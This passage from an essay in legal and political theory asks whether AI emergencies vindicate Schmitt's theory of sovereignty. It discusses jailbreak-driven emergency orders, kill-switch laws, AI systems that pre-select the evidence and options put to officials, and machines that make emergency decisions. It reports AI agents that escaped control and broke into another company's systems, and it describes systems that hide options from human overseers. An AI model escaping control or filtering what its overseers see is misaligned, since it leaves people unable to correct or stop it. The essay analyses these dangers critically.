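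The weak claim would still be true but useless, because the president could only choose among measures that don't work. The strong claim would fail in a different way, because Schmitt's sovereign must be able both to declare an emergency and to decide effectively what to do about it, and the president could do only the first. The agents would not be sovereign either, because something can cause an emergency, as a flood does, without being sovereign.

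Kelsen's norms of competence would be no more help, since a rule about who may stop a system doesn't make anyone able to stop it. In *Algorithmic A-Legality*, Veitch (2025) argues that autonomous AI is moving beyond the distinction between legal and illegal, because it is not a legal person and sanctions don't influence it. Veitch underrates the law, which has long dealt with dangerous animals by holding their owners responsible. But Veitch is probably right that authoritarian states would be just as vulnerable, since a dictator free of every legal limit could not stop these agents either. The last people with a real choice would have been those who built and released the agents, and the law can constrain those people beforehand.

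### Novelty, speed and secrecy

Those who expect an AI emergency to prove Schmitt right can first point out that the dangers are new. Lutnick cited a regulation on military intelligence because no statute dealt with jailbreaks. Time was also short. Rasser describes a 24-hour scramble that began when Amazon's chief executive passed his researchers' findings to the treasury secretary. Officials also can't publicly explain how a jailbreak works without informing criminals, so citizens may have to trust them that the danger is real.

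Each of these is a good reason to let one official act first, which is all the weak claim requires. Secrecy comes closest to supporting the strong claim, because nobody can review a decision without seeing the evidence. But officials can show secret evidence to a few people without publishing it, and the House members offered Lutnick a classified meeting. Novelty is also temporary, and within six weeks of the order, members of Congress had introduced the AI Kill Switch Act.

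### Divided knowledge and shared control

The case that an AI emergency would prove Schmitt wrong begins with what the person deciding would know. Lutnick could not have judged the jailbreak without experts, and the experts disagreed. In *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*, Hendrix interviews the organiser of an open letter in which cybersecurity leaders urged the government to reverse the order. Schmitt would rightly say that somebody must decide because experts disagree. But their disagreement is also a reason to let somebody else correct the decision, since an official who has heard from only one company can easily get it wrong.

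Control over AI is divided too. Perez recounts that when OpenAI's escaped agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Nobody declared an emergency or suspended a law. The incident was small, but in a larger one the government would also depend on the companies that run the machines and on states where it has no authority. In *Locked Down*, Leicht argues that security measures should deliberately distribute power between the executive and the legislature, and between government and outside bodies. Sharing control this way takes time, so it suits a model that might be dangerous next month better than one that is spreading now.

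Legislators can also draft the law beforehand. Rasser expects sceptics to ask how an agency could review in 72 hours what developers test for months. He answers that the agency would check one specific allegation against its results from testing the model before release. That might well have worked for the Amazon jailbreak, but it would work less well for a system nobody had tested.

Rasser's law is only a proposal, and a government that wants to keep its discretion may prefer to have no such law. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* objects that there are no rules at all on how such a model could be switched off. But if a government could have written limits and chose not to, their absence is poor evidence for Schmitt's view that no limits could hold.

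### When machines frame the decision

Both sides so far assume that a person decides. Niu (2026), in *The Chancellor Trap*, doubts that the person's decision will mean much once AI systems select the evidence and draft the options. Niu compares these systems to the secretaries of China's Ming emperors, who attached a proposed answer to each report. The emperor could reject the draft, but then he had to work out an answer himself, so he usually approved it. He kept the formal right to decide while the secretaries did most of the governing. Applying this to Schmitt, Niu argues that a ruler who sees only what a machine has already sorted gradually loses the ability to recognise an exception.

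Niu's statistical evidence is weak. In ten rich democracies between 2016 and 2024, a public database was less likely to record any AI failure in a country after its government had put more services online. This might mean that digital bureaucracies keep their failures hidden, or that they have fewer, as Niu acknowledges. The comparison uses 80 observations and does not concern emergencies.

The argument is stronger than the statistics. A monitoring system might warn a minister at three in the morning that the power grid is under attack, offer her two responses and set a four-minute deadline. The decision she signs is legally hers, but she cannot check which signals the system ignored or which responses it left out. Human advisers also frame decisions, as Amazon's executives did in June, but a minister with more than four minutes can question them or consult a rival adviser.

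The weak claim holds here too, although some of the discretion has passed to whoever designed the system. The strong claim becomes harder to apply, because it is no longer clear whose decision is supposed to found the law. Courts face a similar difficulty, since a court might find that the minister had the power to sign without ever learning what the system hadn't shown her. Legislators could require the system to record the evidence and options it left out, so that a court could at least examine them later.

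### When machines make the decision

In November 2026 AI leaders publicly debated whether humans should willingly step aside for superintelligent AI (Mills 2026, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*). Meta's Alexandr Wang and OpenAI's Sam Altman warned against a "handover" of society or a loss of "agency and control", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026).

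Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes him as saying that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and that society should never sacrifice self-determination for efficiency or security. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that he also accused his rivals of "vibes-based" positioning.

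Castro notes that Amodei's reply distinguishes machines that govern people from machines that do more of people's work. This distinction is hard to maintain in an emergency. Disconnecting an infected computer is ordinary work, but a program that decides a country is under attack and cuts off its banks is doing what Schmitt reserved for the sovereign, even if its makers consider it a security product. None of the three executives publicly favours handing such decisions to a program, but governments could end up doing so by giving it a little more to do after each attack that people were too slow to stop.

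A program of this kind would be compatible with the weak claim, which does not require whoever has discretion to be human. But Schmitt argued against Krabbe that persons rule, not laws, and a machine with the last word would be neither a person nor a law. If the legislature could still switch the machine off, the machine would resemble one of Bodin's commissars, with great power over everyone except those who had appointed it. If nobody could switch it off, it would have the sovereign's power to decide, but no better claim to obedience than the agents that nobody could stop.
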